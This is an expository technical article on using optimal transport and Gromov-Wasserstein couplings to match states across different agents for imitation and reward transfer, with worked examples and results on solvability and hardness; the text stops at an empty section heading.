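# Optimal transport and Gromov-Wasserstein couplings as soft correspondences for imitation and reward transfer

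## Background: imitation across settings and couplings between them

In imitation learning, an agent learns a behaviour from demonstrations, without a hand-written reward function. Most methods assume that the demonstrator and learner have the same body and record the world in the same variables. Cross-domain imitation drops that assumption, so the demonstrations may come from another robot, another simulator or a person. The learner then needs a correspondence between its states and the demonstrator's. Optimal transport, which studies how to move one distribution of mass onto another at the least cost, supplies this correspondence as a table of weights. The same table can also transfer rewards or human preference labels from one task to another.

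In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used a simulated pendulum that swings itself upright as the demonstrator and a cartpole, a pole hinged to a sliding cart, as the learner. The pendulum is the source setting, where the demonstrations come from, and the cartpole is the target setting, where the agent must act. They count three dimensions for the pendulum's states and actions together, and five for the cartpole's. A person can easily see that the upright pole corresponds to the upright pendulum, but the data contain only a list of triples and a list of quintuples, without any pairing between their entries.

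### Behaviour as a distribution

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually models a setting as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of the next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$

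For imitation the useful summary of a policy is its occupancy measure, the distribution of the state-action pairs that it visits:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,q_0(s,a) + \gamma\, q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \cdots\right].$$

Here $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent, following $\pi$, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to 1. If an agent starts in state A, moves to B after one step and stays there, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ its occupancy measure puts weight 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. The expected discounted return of a policy is the average of $R$ under $\rho_\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward function, so a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure does as well as the expert even if the reward is unknown. In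 practice an algorithm receives a finite trajectory of $T$ steps and usually puts weight $1/T$ on each, ignoring the discount.

This turns imitation into the problem of bringing one distribution close to another, so the choice of distance measure matters. Generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), the best-known method of the 2010s, trains a classifier to separate expert data from learner data. In effect, it minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two densities point by point. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learner early in training often visits states that the expert never visits. A pointwise divergence then saturates, taking nearly the same value for a near miss as for a distant one, just when the learner most needs guidance. Optimal transport also measures how far apart the two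 distributions are.

### Couplings

Suppose a demonstration has two states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with weight 1/2, and a learner's trajectory has three, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, each with weight 1/3. A coupling, or transport plan, is a table of non-negative numbers whose rows add up to the source weights and whose columns add up to the target weights. These fixed sums are the marginals. One coupling of the two sets is:

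| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| column sum | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The state $x_1$ has two partners here, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $y_2$ also has two, $x_1$ and $x_2$. No function in either direction can express this. A function from source to target would have to send all of $x_1$'s weight, which is 1/2, to a single $y$ that can receive only 1/3. A function from target to source would send all of each $y$'s weight to a single $x$, so each $x$ would receive a multiple of 1/3, which cannot equal 1/2. A coupling that spreads a point's weight over several partners is a soft match, and one that pairs points one to one is a hard match.

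Many tables satisfy the same marginals, including the one with 1/6 in every cell, which contains no information about which state goes with which. The definition doesn't require the $x$'s and $y$'s to be in the same space, or in any space at all. The marginals constrain only the weights, so we need another criterion to choose a good table.

### The Wasserstein distance

In ordinary optimal transport that something is a ground cost $c(x,y)$, the cost of matching one unit of weight at $x$ to one unit at $y$. The best coupling is the one with the smallest total cost:

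$$\min_{\Gamma}\ \sum_{i,j} c(x_i, y_j)\,\Gamma_{ij}.$$

When $c$ is a metric, this minimum is the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the two distributions. When $c$ is a metric raised to the power $p$, the $p$-th root of the minimum is the $p$-Wasserstein distance. In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) use the traditional picture in which the learner's state-action pairs are piles of dirt, the expert's are holes, and the coupling is a plan for filling the holes with the least carrying.

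Suppose the states in the table above are positions on a line, with the demonstration at 0 and 4 and the learner at 0, 2 and 4, and let the cost be the distance between positions. Only the two entries of 1/6 in the middle column contribute to the total cost. Each covers a distance of 2, so the total is 2/3. No coupling has a lower total, because the learner's state at 2 has weight 1/3 and is 2 away from both demonstration states. The uninformative table with 1/6 everywhere has a total cost of 2.

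A small Wasserstein distance also limits how much worse the learner can be. If the unknown reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of ground distance, the returns of learner and expert differ by at most $L \cdot W_1/(1-\gamma)$. This follows from Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which equates $W_1$ with the largest difference in average value between the two distributions over all functions of slope at most 1. The bound is loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1 (with $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100). It is also loose when the ground distance places states with very different rewards close together, because $L$ is then large.

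### Turning transport cost into reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, and the coupling gives one almost for free. Each learner state pays for its own column of the table:

$$r(y_j) = -\sum_i c(x_i, y_j)\,\Gamma_{ij}.$$

In the example, the learner's states at 0 and 4 get reward 0 and the state at 2 gets −2/3. The rewards add up to minus the total transport cost, so a learner that maximises them reduces the Wasserstein distance to the demonstration. These are pseudo-rewards, which an algorithm computes and gives to the agent in place of rewards from the environment.

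The best coupling depends on the whole trajectory, so the reward of an early step is unknown until the episode ends. PWIL, the method of Dadashi and colleagues, avoids this delay with a greedy coupling. At each step it matches the learner's new state-action pair to the nearest expert pairs that still have weight left, and never revises the match. The greedy plan is a valid coupling but usually not the optimal one, so its cost is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Their illustration has three learner states and three expert states on a line. The greedy plan matches the learner's second state to the expert's second state because the third learner state has not appeared yet, and its total cost is 7, compared with 5 for the optimal plan. PWIL then converts the cost $c_i$ of step $i$ into the reward $5\exp(-5Tc_i/\sqrt{|S|+|A|})$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of state and action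 dimensions. In 2020, PWIL learned to run on Humanoid, a simulated human body, from every twentieth step of a single demonstration. Dadashi and colleagues describe it as the first method to do so.

Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, objected that the error of a greedy coupling is hard to quantify. They instead computed the coupling once the trajectory was complete, using the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative solver that favours spread-out couplings. They also replaced the hand-made ground cost with the cosine distance between features learned by a neural network. The network is trained to increase the transport cost while the policy is trained to reduce it, which brings back the adversarial training that PWIL was designed to avoid.

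Papagiannis and Li learn the cost partly because the same state-action pair can receive quite different rewards in different trajectories, a problem that applies to every method of this kind. In the line example, suppose the learner visits 0, 0 and 2 instead of 0, 2 and 4. The learner now has 2/3 of its weight at 0, while the demonstration has only 1/2 there, so the surplus of 1/6 must be matched to 4. The two visits to 0 then have a total transport cost of 2/3, an average reward of −1/3 each, whereas a visit to 0 had no cost before. The reward changed because the learner spent a larger share of its time at 0 than the demonstrator did. This is correct as a signal for matching distributions, but it means that the pseudo-reward is not a function of state and action alone, whereas the reward in an MDP should be.

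The third variant works offline, on a fixed set of recorded trajectories without rewards. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) couples each recorded trajectory with an expert demonstration, labels every step with its negative transport cost, rescales the labels, and passes the data to a standard offline learning algorithm. The matches are soft. In the paper's illustration, one learner state sends most of its weight to the expert's third state and a little to the fourth. Labelling a million steps took about a minute on one graphics card. Over nine locomotion datasets, the policies reached a total score of 685.5 with a single demonstration, against 692.4 for the same learning algorithm with the true rewards and 588.5 for the best of three rival methods for imitation without rewards. The gap between transport labels and true rewards was larger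 on some datasets. The transport labels led to a score of 78.7 against 66.2 on one dataset for a hopping robot, but 66.0 against 73.8 on one for a two-legged walker.

These are strong results for 2023, but the test was very easy for the ground cost. Luo and colleagues took each demonstration from the dataset they then labelled, choosing the episode with the highest true return, so the body, simulator and state variables matched exactly. Later work on same-space transport has mostly focused on the cost and the handling of time. All the couplings described so far ignore the order of states in a trajectory, so they may match the start of one run to the end of another. Zhu and colleagues describe two methods from 2024 that address this. TemporalOT matches only steps with nearby time indices and compares short windows instead of single frames, while AILOT compares pairs of states a few steps apart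 in a learned representation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, across this whole family of methods, a poor ground cost or weak alignment in time can produce misleading rewards.

### No ground cost between different bodies

The pendulum and the cartpole have no ground cost between their states, because Euclidean distance subtracts vectors coordinate by coordinate, and a pendulum state has three coordinates while a cartpole state has five. Padding the pendulum state with two zeros would make the distance computable, but the result would depend on the order in which the coordinates are listed. For example, the source pendulum state (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is at distance 0 from the target cartpole state (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Listing the target's coordinates in reverse order changes nothing about the robot, but the target state becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the distance becomes $\sqrt{2}$.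 Reordering the columns in a data file would therefore change the costs, and so possibly the coupling and the reward.

Subtracting one agent's state from another's can be meaningless even when both states have the same number of dimensions. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017) includes an experiment with two arms, one driven by motors at its joints and the other by tendons. The first arm's state consists of joint angles and joint velocities, and the second's consists of tendon lengths and tendon velocities. A reward should not depend on the difference between an angle and a length.

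### Learned maps and what they required

Earlier work learned the missing correspondence as an explicit function. Gupta and colleagues did this in 2017 for a three-link arm and a four-link arm. They assumed that both arms could already perform some simpler tasks, called proxy tasks (reaching a target, inserting a peg and moving a block). They then paired corresponding states from successful runs of these tasks. The simplest rule paired the states that the two arms visited at the same time step. A second rule used dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit another and so tolerates different speeds.

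They then trained two neural networks, $f$ for the source arm and $g$ for the target arm, to send paired states to nearby points in a shared feature space. Networks that output zero for everything would meet that aim, so they added decoders that reconstruct each original state from its features, which forces the networks to keep information. The distance $\lVert f(s_{\text{source}}) - g(s_{\text{target}}) \rVert$ serves as a ground cost. On a new task, they gave the target arm an extra reward for staying close to the source arm's features at each time step.

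The new task was to press a button behind a narrow opening, with a reward that depended only on how far the button had moved. The four-link arm never succeeded in 75 rounds of training without transfer, but it reached an almost perfect success rate in 7 rounds with the learned features. Training on all three proxy tasks worked better than training on any one of them. A network that predicted target states directly from source states did much worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because some parts of one arm's state have no counterpart in the other's, yet a direct map must still predict them. Another baseline, unsupervised manifold alignment, matched the two state spaces using the pairwise distances within each. It also performed poorly, but it could only learn linear maps, so its failure is weak evidence against using internal distances.

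*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for paired states. The method learns a map $f$ from the learner's states to the expert's and a map $g$ from the expert's actions to the learner's. To act, the learner translates its state with $f$, applies the expert's policy to the result, and translates the chosen action back with $g$. Training adjusts the maps so that translated transitions resemble real expert transitions and the combined policy performs well. Once the maps are trained, the learner can take on a new task from expert demonstrations without further interaction with the environment, whereas PWIL and the method of Papagiannis and Li need new interaction for each task.

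The method again required a set of tasks with demonstrations in both settings, this time unpaired, and the tasks had to be varied enough to exclude maps that fit them by accident. Kim and colleagues call two MDPs alignable if one reduces to the other, meaning that a function can merge the states of the richer one into those of the poorer one while preserving the dynamics and the optimal behaviour. Because the definition allows merging in only one direction, it excludes pairs of settings in which each has detail that the other lacks, like the table in which $x_1$ and $y_2$ both have two partners. Their experiments did, however, include pairs that met the definition only loosely.

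In 2021, Raychaudhuri and colleagues published another method that learns a state map from unpaired data, and according to Fickinger and colleagues, it also needed proxy tasks. Fickinger and colleagues object that all this work's reliance on proxy tasks excludes the cases where cross-domain imitation would be most useful, those with an expert nobody has seen before or a new robot that has not yet mastered anything. The objection is fair where no shared history exists, but it is weaker for two robots that have worked in the same laboratory for a year. Some later methods have gone back to using a few known pairs as anchors.

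The pendulum and the cartpole each have a distance between their own states, which requires neither a proxy task nor shared coordinates. Reversing the order of the cartpole's five coordinates does not change the distances between its states. Fickinger and colleagues built their method on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which scores a coupling using only these distances within each system.

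## How the Gromov-Wasserstein distance matches points by their internal distances

The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance compares two metric measure spaces. Each is a set of points with a distance between every two points and a weight on each point, where the weights sum to 1. For a policy, the points are the state-action pairs it visits, and the weights are its occupancy measure. The distance between state-action pairs has to be chosen. Fickinger and colleagues, for example, add a distance between states to a distance between actions. Facundo Mémoli introduced the GW distance in 2007 to compare geometric shapes, such as scanned objects, which also lack common coordinates.

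### The objective

Let the source points $x_i$ have distances $d_X$ between them, and the target points $y_j$ distances $d_Y$. For a coupling $\Gamma$ with the right marginals, the squared GW objective is

$$E(\Gamma) = \sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\big(d_X(x_i,x_k)-d_Y(y_j,y_l)\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}.$$

The GW distance is the square root of the smallest value of $E$ over all couplings.

The sum runs over pairs of matches, one sending weight from $x_i$ to $y_j$ and the other from $x_k$ to $y_l$. The bracket is the difference between the distance from $x_i$ to $x_k$ and the distance from $y_j$ to $y_l$. The factor $\Gamma_{ij}\Gamma_{kl}$ is large when both matches carry a lot of weight, and zero when either carries none. No term contains a distance from an $x$ to a $y$, so the formula needs no ground cost.

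When $i = k$ but $j \neq l$, a single source point has two partners. The source point's distance to itself is 0, so the term becomes $d_Y(y_j,y_l)^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\Gamma_{il}$. Splitting a point between two partners therefore adds to the objective, and adds more the further apart the partners are.

Suppose the source points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, the target points lie at 10, 12 and 13, and every point has weight 1/3. The source distances are 1 (from 0 to 1), 2 (from 1 to 3) and 3 (from 0 to 3). The target distances are 2 (from 10 to 12), 1 (from 12 to 13) and 3 (from 10 to 13). The order-preserving match sends 0 to 10, 1 to 12 and 3 to 13. It pairs the source distances 1, 2 and 3 with the target distances 2, 1 and 3, so the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0. The sum counts each pair of points in both orders, and each term has weight 1/9, so the cost is $2 \times 2/9 = 4/9$. The reversed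 match sends 0 to 13, 1 to 12 and 3 to 10, so all three distances agree and the cost is 0.

The other four one-to-one matches have costs between 4/9 and 16/9. The uninformative table, with 1/9 in every cell, has a higher cost, 8/3.

Expanding the square makes the objective easier to understand. The term with $d_X^2$ depends only on the source weights and the term with $d_Y^2$ only on the target weights, and the marginals fix both. Minimising $E$ therefore means maximising

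$$\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l} d_X(x_i,x_k)\,d_Y(y_j,y_l)\,\Gamma_{ij}\Gamma_{kl},$$

so a good coupling matches long distances with long distances and short ones with short ones. In the example the two fixed terms are 28/9 each. The last sum is 28/9 for the reversed match and 26/9 for the order-preserving one, and twice the shortfall gives the cost of 4/9.

### A ground cost that depends on the match

In ordinary optimal transport, the cost of matching $x_i$ to $y_j$ is known in advance. In the GW objective it depends on all the other matches. If we hold one copy of the coupling fixed, the cost of a single match is

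$$C_\Gamma(x_i,y_j) = \sum_{k,l}\big(d_X(x_i,x_k)-d_Y(y_j,y_l)\big)^2\,\Gamma_{kl}.$$

This is a ground cost between the two settings, which pendulum and cartpole states lacked. For the reversed match in the example, it is:

| | 10 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 19/3 |

The reversed match is itself the optimal way to move the weights under these costs. Dumont, Lacombe and Vialard (2022), in *On the existence of Monge maps for the Gromov-Wasserstein problem*, use the general fact that every optimal GW coupling is also an optimal transport plan for the ground cost it generates.

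A coupling can be the lowest-cost plan under its own ground cost without minimizing the GW cost. Under the ground cost computed from the order-preserving match, that match's three pairs have costs of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and every other pair has a cost of 2 or more. The order-preserving match therefore has the lowest total cost under its own ground cost, although its GW cost is 4/9 and the reversed match's is 0. This can happen because the only evidence for where a point belongs is the partners of the other points, which may also be wrong. The best coupling is therefore hard to find by local improvement.

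### When the distance is zero

An isometry is a one-to-one map that keeps all distances. Mémoli proved in 2011 that the GW distance between two spaces is zero exactly when an isometry between them also preserves the weights. (Points of zero weight don't count.)

For finite sets the proof is short. If such a map exists, the coupling that follows it makes every term in the sum zero. Conversely, suppose the sum is zero. Then for any two matches with positive weight, the distance between their source points equals the distance between their target points. If two such matches share a source point, their target points are at distance 0 and are therefore the same point. The same holds with source and target exchanged, so the coupling is one-to-one. It also preserves all distances, and its marginals ensure that matched points have equal weight.

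Fickinger and colleagues cite the theorem but leave out the weights. They call two policies isometric if a distance-preserving map exists between the state-action pairs they visit, and conclude that the GW distance between such policies is zero. A counterexample is an expert that spends half its time in each of two states at distance 1, and a learner that spends 90% of its time in one of two states at distance 1 and 10% in the other. The states are isometric, but the best coupling must split one expert state between both learner states, and $E$ is 0.48. The counterexample does not affect their main theorem, because the isometry in its proof also maps one policy's occupancy measure to the other's. But it shows that the GW distance depends on how much time an agent spends in each state as well as on the shape of the region it visits.

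Shifting, rotating or reflecting a set of points in Euclidean space does not change its internal distances, so it does not change the GW distance. The two sets can also have different numbers of coordinates. If the target points are in a plane, at (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4), their distances are still 2, 1 and 3, so the match with 0, 1 and 3 on a line still has a GW cost of 0. This is why the method can compare pendulum states with cartpole states.

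The GW distance cannot distinguish a motion from its mirror image. For example, it can be zero between a robot that turns left and one that turns right by the same amounts. *Beyond Procrustes distances* (2026) proposes a variant that captures chirality, the difference between a left and a right hand. When a space has an isometry onto itself, several couplings are equally good.

Changes of scale do affect the distance. If the source points move to 0, 2 and 6, the reversed match pairs the distances 2, 4 and 6 with 1, 2 and 3, and its cost rises from 0 to 28/9. It is still better than the order-preserving match, which now costs 4. Doubling all source distances doubles the sum of products that the best coupling maximises, whichever coupling is used, so the same coupling remains best. A uniform change of units therefore changes the GW distance, and any reward computed from it, without changing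 the unregularised coupling. Rescaling only some coordinates, such as velocities but not positions, changes the proportions between distances and can change the coupling too.

### Why the optimum is often one-to-one

For ordinary Euclidean distances, the best GW coupling is often hard rather than soft, although couplings are usually described as soft correspondences. This happens because the objective is concave over the set of couplings, meaning that its value at a mixture of two couplings is at least the same mixture of their values.

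In the example, an equal mixture of the order-preserving and reversed matches sends 1 to 12 and splits both 0 and 3 equally between 10 and 13. The two matches have costs of 4/9 and 0, which average 2/9, but the mixture has a cost of 20/9. Splitting the points contributes 2 of this. The two halves of point 0 are 3 apart in the target, while point 0 is at distance 0 from itself in the source. The same is true of point 3, and together these two mismatches contribute 1. The other 1 comes from 10 and 13 each being matched to both 0 and 3, which are 3 apart in the source.

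Concavity follows from a property of the distances. Let $Q$ be the difference between two couplings. Because the couplings have the same marginals, every row and column of $Q$ adds up to 0. The cost at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two costs by

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l} d_X(x_i,x_k)\,d_Y(y_j,y_l)\,Q_{ij}Q_{kl}.$$

The example gives 2 here, the gap between 2/9 and 20/9. The objective is concave if this quantity is never negative. A distance is conditionally negative definite if

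$$\sum_{i,k} u_i u_k\, d(x_i,x_k) \le 0$$

for every list of numbers $u_i$ that add up to 0. Put more concretely, take any two clouds of points, each with total weight 1. Twice the average distance from one cloud to the other must be at least the sum of the average distances within the clouds. If both $d_X$ and $d_Y$ have this property, the two minus signs cancel and the midpoint formula becomes a sum of squares. Vayer (2026), in *On sparsity, extremal structure, and monotonicity properties*, proves that for the squared objective and true distances this condition on both spaces is necessary as well as sufficient.

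Distances on a line satisfy the condition because $|a-b|$ is the length of the set of thresholds $t$ that separate $a$ from $b$. Working through the sum one threshold at a time gives

$$\sum_{i,k} u_i u_k\,|x_i-x_k| = -2\int \Big(\sum_{x_i>t} u_i\Big)^2 dt,$$

which cannot be positive. With the source points 0, 1 and 3 and $u = (1,-2,1)$, both sides equal −6. Euclidean distances in any number of dimensions have the property too, and so do squared Euclidean distances, which many mathematical papers use in place of $d_X$ and $d_Y$. A sum of two such distances also qualifies, so Fickinger and colleagues stay within this class if their state and action distances are both Euclidean.

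The set of couplings is a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, and every coupling is a weighted average of corners. The value of a concave function at such an average is at least the weighted average of its values at those corners, so it is at least the smallest of those values. Some corner therefore minimizes the function. If the two sets have the same number of points and all points have equal weight, the corners are exactly the one-to-one matches, by a theorem of Birkhoff.

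Maron and Lipman (2018), in *(Probably) Concave Graph Matching*, prove a stronger result for plain Euclidean distances between distinct points. The objective is then strictly concave, so every optimal coupling is one-to-one. With squared Euclidean distances, the objective can be flat in some directions, so only at least one optimal coupling is guaranteed to be one-to-one. Dumont and colleagues credit this weaker result to Maron and Lipman and to Vayer's doctoral thesis, *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020).

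This argument depends on how the objective scores soft tables. If $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two tables of distances, then on one-to-one matches $E(\Gamma)$ equals $\lVert D_X\Gamma-\Gamma D_Y\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared entries of that matrix. Much of the graph-matching literature minimises this formula instead. It is convex, and Maron and Lipman note that its minimiser is often not a one-to-one match. In the example, the convex formula scores the uninformative table at 4/27, lower than the 4/9 of the order-preserving match. The GW objective scores the uninformative table at 8/3.

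### Where softness comes from

A coupling can be soft because the two sets have different numbers of points or different weights. If we remove the target point at 12 and give the points at 10 and 13 weight 1/2 each, every coupling must split a point, as with the two-by-three table in the previous section. One optimal coupling sends 0 to 13 and 3 to 10, and splits the point at 1 equally between 10 and 13. Its cost is 29/18, and exchanging 10 and 13 gives the same cost.

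The equal split comes from the weights, not from the position of the middle point, which lies closer to 0 than to 3. Moving that point from 1 to 0.1 or 2.9 leaves the coupling unchanged, because 13 and 10 each still have 1/6 of the weight left after 0 and 3 are matched. If the weights at 13 and 10 were 2/3 and 1/3, the best coupling would send each point whole, with 0 and 1 going to 13 and 3 going to 10, at a cost of 4/9. *Gromov-Wasserstein Quantization and Clustering* (2026) contains a general result of this type for summarising a large space by $n$ points, with inner products, which measure the angle and length of vectors, in place of distances. In that setting, an optimal summary assigns each original point wholly to one cluster, and the clusters determine the weights of the $n$ points.

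The softness caused by unequal numbers or weights is also limited. Each positive entry of a coupling can be drawn as a line between a source point and a target point. If some of these lines form a closed loop, alternately adding and subtracting a small weight around the loop gives another coupling with the same row and column sums, and swapping the signs gives a second. The original coupling is the midpoint of these two, so it is not a corner. A corner therefore contains no loops, which means that with $n$ source and $m$ target points it has at most $n+m-1$ positive entries. The table in the previous section, with two demonstration states and three learner states, has four, the maximum. If both distances are conditionally negative definite, some optimal coupling between a 1,000-step demonstration and an 800-step episode has at most 1,799 positive entries out of 800,000.

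Many solvers also soften the coupling through entropic regularisation, which adds a term that favours spread-out tables. A strong enough term pulls the answer towards the uninformative table even when an exact one-to-one match exists. Averaging couplings has a similar effect. The three-to-two example has two best couplings, each with a cost of 29/18, but their average has 1/6 in every cell and a cost of 65/18. Averaging the results of several runs can therefore give a table that is worse than any of them.

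The remaining source is the choice of distance. An engineer might measure the distance between two positions in a maze by the number of moves separating them. Suppose two corridors each open onto the same three rooms, so that a corridor and a room are one move apart, while any two rooms, or the two corridors, are two moves apart. Twice the average distance between corridors and rooms is 2. Counting each place's zero distance to itself, the average distance is 1 within the corridors and 4/3 within the rooms, for a total of 7/3. Since 2 is less than 7/3, the inequality fails, and the argument for a one-to-one optimum no longer applies. Vayer gives examples where the inequality fails and no one-to-one match is optimal.

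Such cases may be rare. A concave function curves downwards in every direction, and Maron and Lipman show that a weaker condition often has nearly the same consequences. If a large matrix has curvature −1 in 51% of its directions and +1 in the other 49%, a randomly chosen direction is still very unlikely to curve upwards. For a broad family of random objectives, they show that the chance of a local minimum not being a one-to-one match is at most $\exp(-c n^2)$, where $c$ is a positive constant. They also report that distances along curved surfaces behave this way in practice. But distances between a robot's states are not random matrices, so the bound is only suggestive for imitation.

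Fickinger and colleagues give every step of a trajectory the same weight. If the distances are Euclidean and the trajectories have equal length and no repeated state-action pairs, an exact solution of their problem is therefore a one-to-one match. Any soft entries in the computed coupling would come from the solver and are not evidence that a state has two counterparts. Vayer also notes that the objective stays concave when a linear term is added, so the one-to-one result also holds for fused Gromov-Wasserstein, which adds an ordinary ground cost on features that both settings share.

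### When the best coupling is a function

A trajectory is a finite sample, but a policy in a continuous state space can have a continuous occupancy measure, which Birkhoff's theorem does not cover. A Gromov-Monge map sends each source point to a single target point, carries the source weights to the target weights, and has the smallest GW cost of any function that does so. An optimal coupling exists under mild conditions, but there may be no function that carries the source weights to the target weights, as in the three-to-two example.

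Dumont and colleagues study distributions of bounded extent in Euclidean space. They assume the source space has at least as many dimensions as the target space and the source distribution has a density, which rules out single points with positive weight. Under these assumptions, some optimal coupling is a function if the objective uses inner products instead of distances. A drawback of inner products is that they change when the points are shifted. For example, the sets {0, 1, 3} and {10, 11, 13} have GW distance zero with ordinary distances but not with inner products.

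For squared distances they prove less. Some optimal coupling is always a 2-map, meaning that it lies on the graphs of two functions, so a source point has at most two partners. The number two comes from the ground cost that an optimal coupling generates. After both distributions have been centred, it is

$$C(x,y) = -\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2 - 4\langle Mx, y\rangle,$$

up to terms that don't affect the match. Here $M$ is the average of $yx^{\top}$ under the coupling. When $M$ has full rank, the possible partners of a given $x$ are solutions of a quadratic equation, which has at most two. If the rank of $M$ is at least two below the target's dimension, Dumont and colleagues show that an optimal function exists after all. But $M$ depends on the optimal coupling, so one cannot check this condition beforehand.

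They also constructed distributions on a line for which the computed optimum is a 2-map and not a function. They computed it on a finite grid and have no proof that the continuous optimum has the same form. Four years later, *Beyond Procrustes distances* still describes the existence of maps for squared Euclidean distances as an open problem. Maps are known to exist only in special cases. Karl-Theodor Sturm proved that if both distributions have densities and are symmetric under all rotations about their centres, every optimal coupling is a function, unique up to rotation. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves that even for two normal distributions, the best coupling is not jointly normal when one is on a line and the other is in a higher-dimensional space.

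An optimal match that is a function may also fail to keep points in order. In 2019 Vayer and colleagues claimed that when two sets have the same number of equally weighted points on a line, and distances are squared, the best match always pairs the points in sorted order or in reverse. This is true for up to three points, but Beinert and colleagues found a counterexample for seven or more, and Dumont and colleagues found others by gradient descent. For randomly generated points, one of the two sorted matches is usually best.

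A function is useful to an agent because it covers states outside the sample, for which a coupling has no entry. Sotiropoulou and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Strongly Isomorphic Neural Optimal Transport Across Incomparable Spaces*, train neural networks to produce a function directly. One network is trained to map the source to a reference space of the same dimension while preserving all distances and weights, and a second to map the reference space to the target with as little distortion as possible. They prove that splitting the function this way loses nothing, provided an optimal function exists, and that suitable networks can approximate any function that carries the source weights to the target weights. Their experiments, which they call preliminary, recovered known optimal functions on synthetic data and did not involve agents or trajectories.

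## How the coupling is computed

With three points on each side, there are only six one-to-one matches, so we can score them all. With 20 points there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, and a robot demonstration usually has hundreds of steps. Practical solvers therefore start from some coupling and improve it iteratively, so the result can depend on the starting coupling.

### A problem that is never convex

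The unknowns are the $nm$ entries of the coupling. The constraints on them are linear and the objective $E$ is a sum of products of two unknowns, which makes this a quadratic program. If such a program is convex, every local minimum is also a global one, and standard methods find it quickly. The GW program is never convex once both settings have at least two points. Take two source points and two target points, and shift a small weight $t$ from the pairs $(x_1,y_2)$ and $(x_2,y_1)$ to the pairs $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$. The row and column sums stay the same, and the part of $E$ that is quadratic in $t$ is

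$$-8\,d_X(x_1,x_2)\,d_Y(y_1,y_2)\,t^2,$$

which is always negative.

Kravtsova (2024), in *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, reaches the same conclusion by showing that the matrix of coefficients always has a negative eigenvalue. Strictly, that isn't enough, because the eigenvector might describe a change that breaks the marginals, but the two-by-two shift fills this gap. Her smallest example has two points at distance 1 in each setting, with weights 1/2 and 1/2 in one and 1/4 and 3/4 in the other. Its couplings form a line segment. $E$ is 3/8 at both ends and rises to 1/2 in the middle, so the two end couplings are equally good and those between them are worse.

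Many papers describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for every instance would give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The usual argument was that GW is a special case of quadratic programming, or a form of the quadratic assignment problem, both of which are NP-hard in general. This argument doesn't establish that GW is NP-hard, because a special case can be easier than the general problem. For example, ordinary optimal transport is a quadratic program whose quadratic part is zero, and it is easy to solve. Kravtsova wrote in 2024 that she knew of no proof for GW.

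In *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026) give what they believe is the first correct proof that computing the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is NP-hard. The proof holds for every exponent $p \ge 1$, not only the square, even when the two graphs have the same number of vertices and all vertices have equal weight. It starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether $3m$ numbers can be divided into $m$ triples with equal sums. Each number becomes a path with that many vertices, and each triple becomes a cycle, so three paths fit exactly around a cycle if their numbers have the right sum. Most of the proof shows that a soft coupling cannot get around this requirement by spreading one path over several cycles.

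*A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) gives a simpler proof of NP-hardness for the squared objective. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph has a closed tour that visits every vertex exactly once. One setting is a ring of $n$ points, with squared distance 1 between neighbours and 2 between all other pairs. The other is the graph's vertices, with squared distance slightly below 2 between connected vertices and exactly 2 between the rest. The best match places ring neighbours on connected vertices wherever it can, so its objective value can be used to decide whether a tour exists. Because both settings are Euclidean and the objective compares squared distances, some best coupling is guaranteed to be one-to-one, but the problem is still hard.

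These are worst-case results, so they do not show that matching a pendulum to a cartpole is hard. Breitung and colleagues leave open whether approximating the GW distance is also hard.

### Conditional gradient

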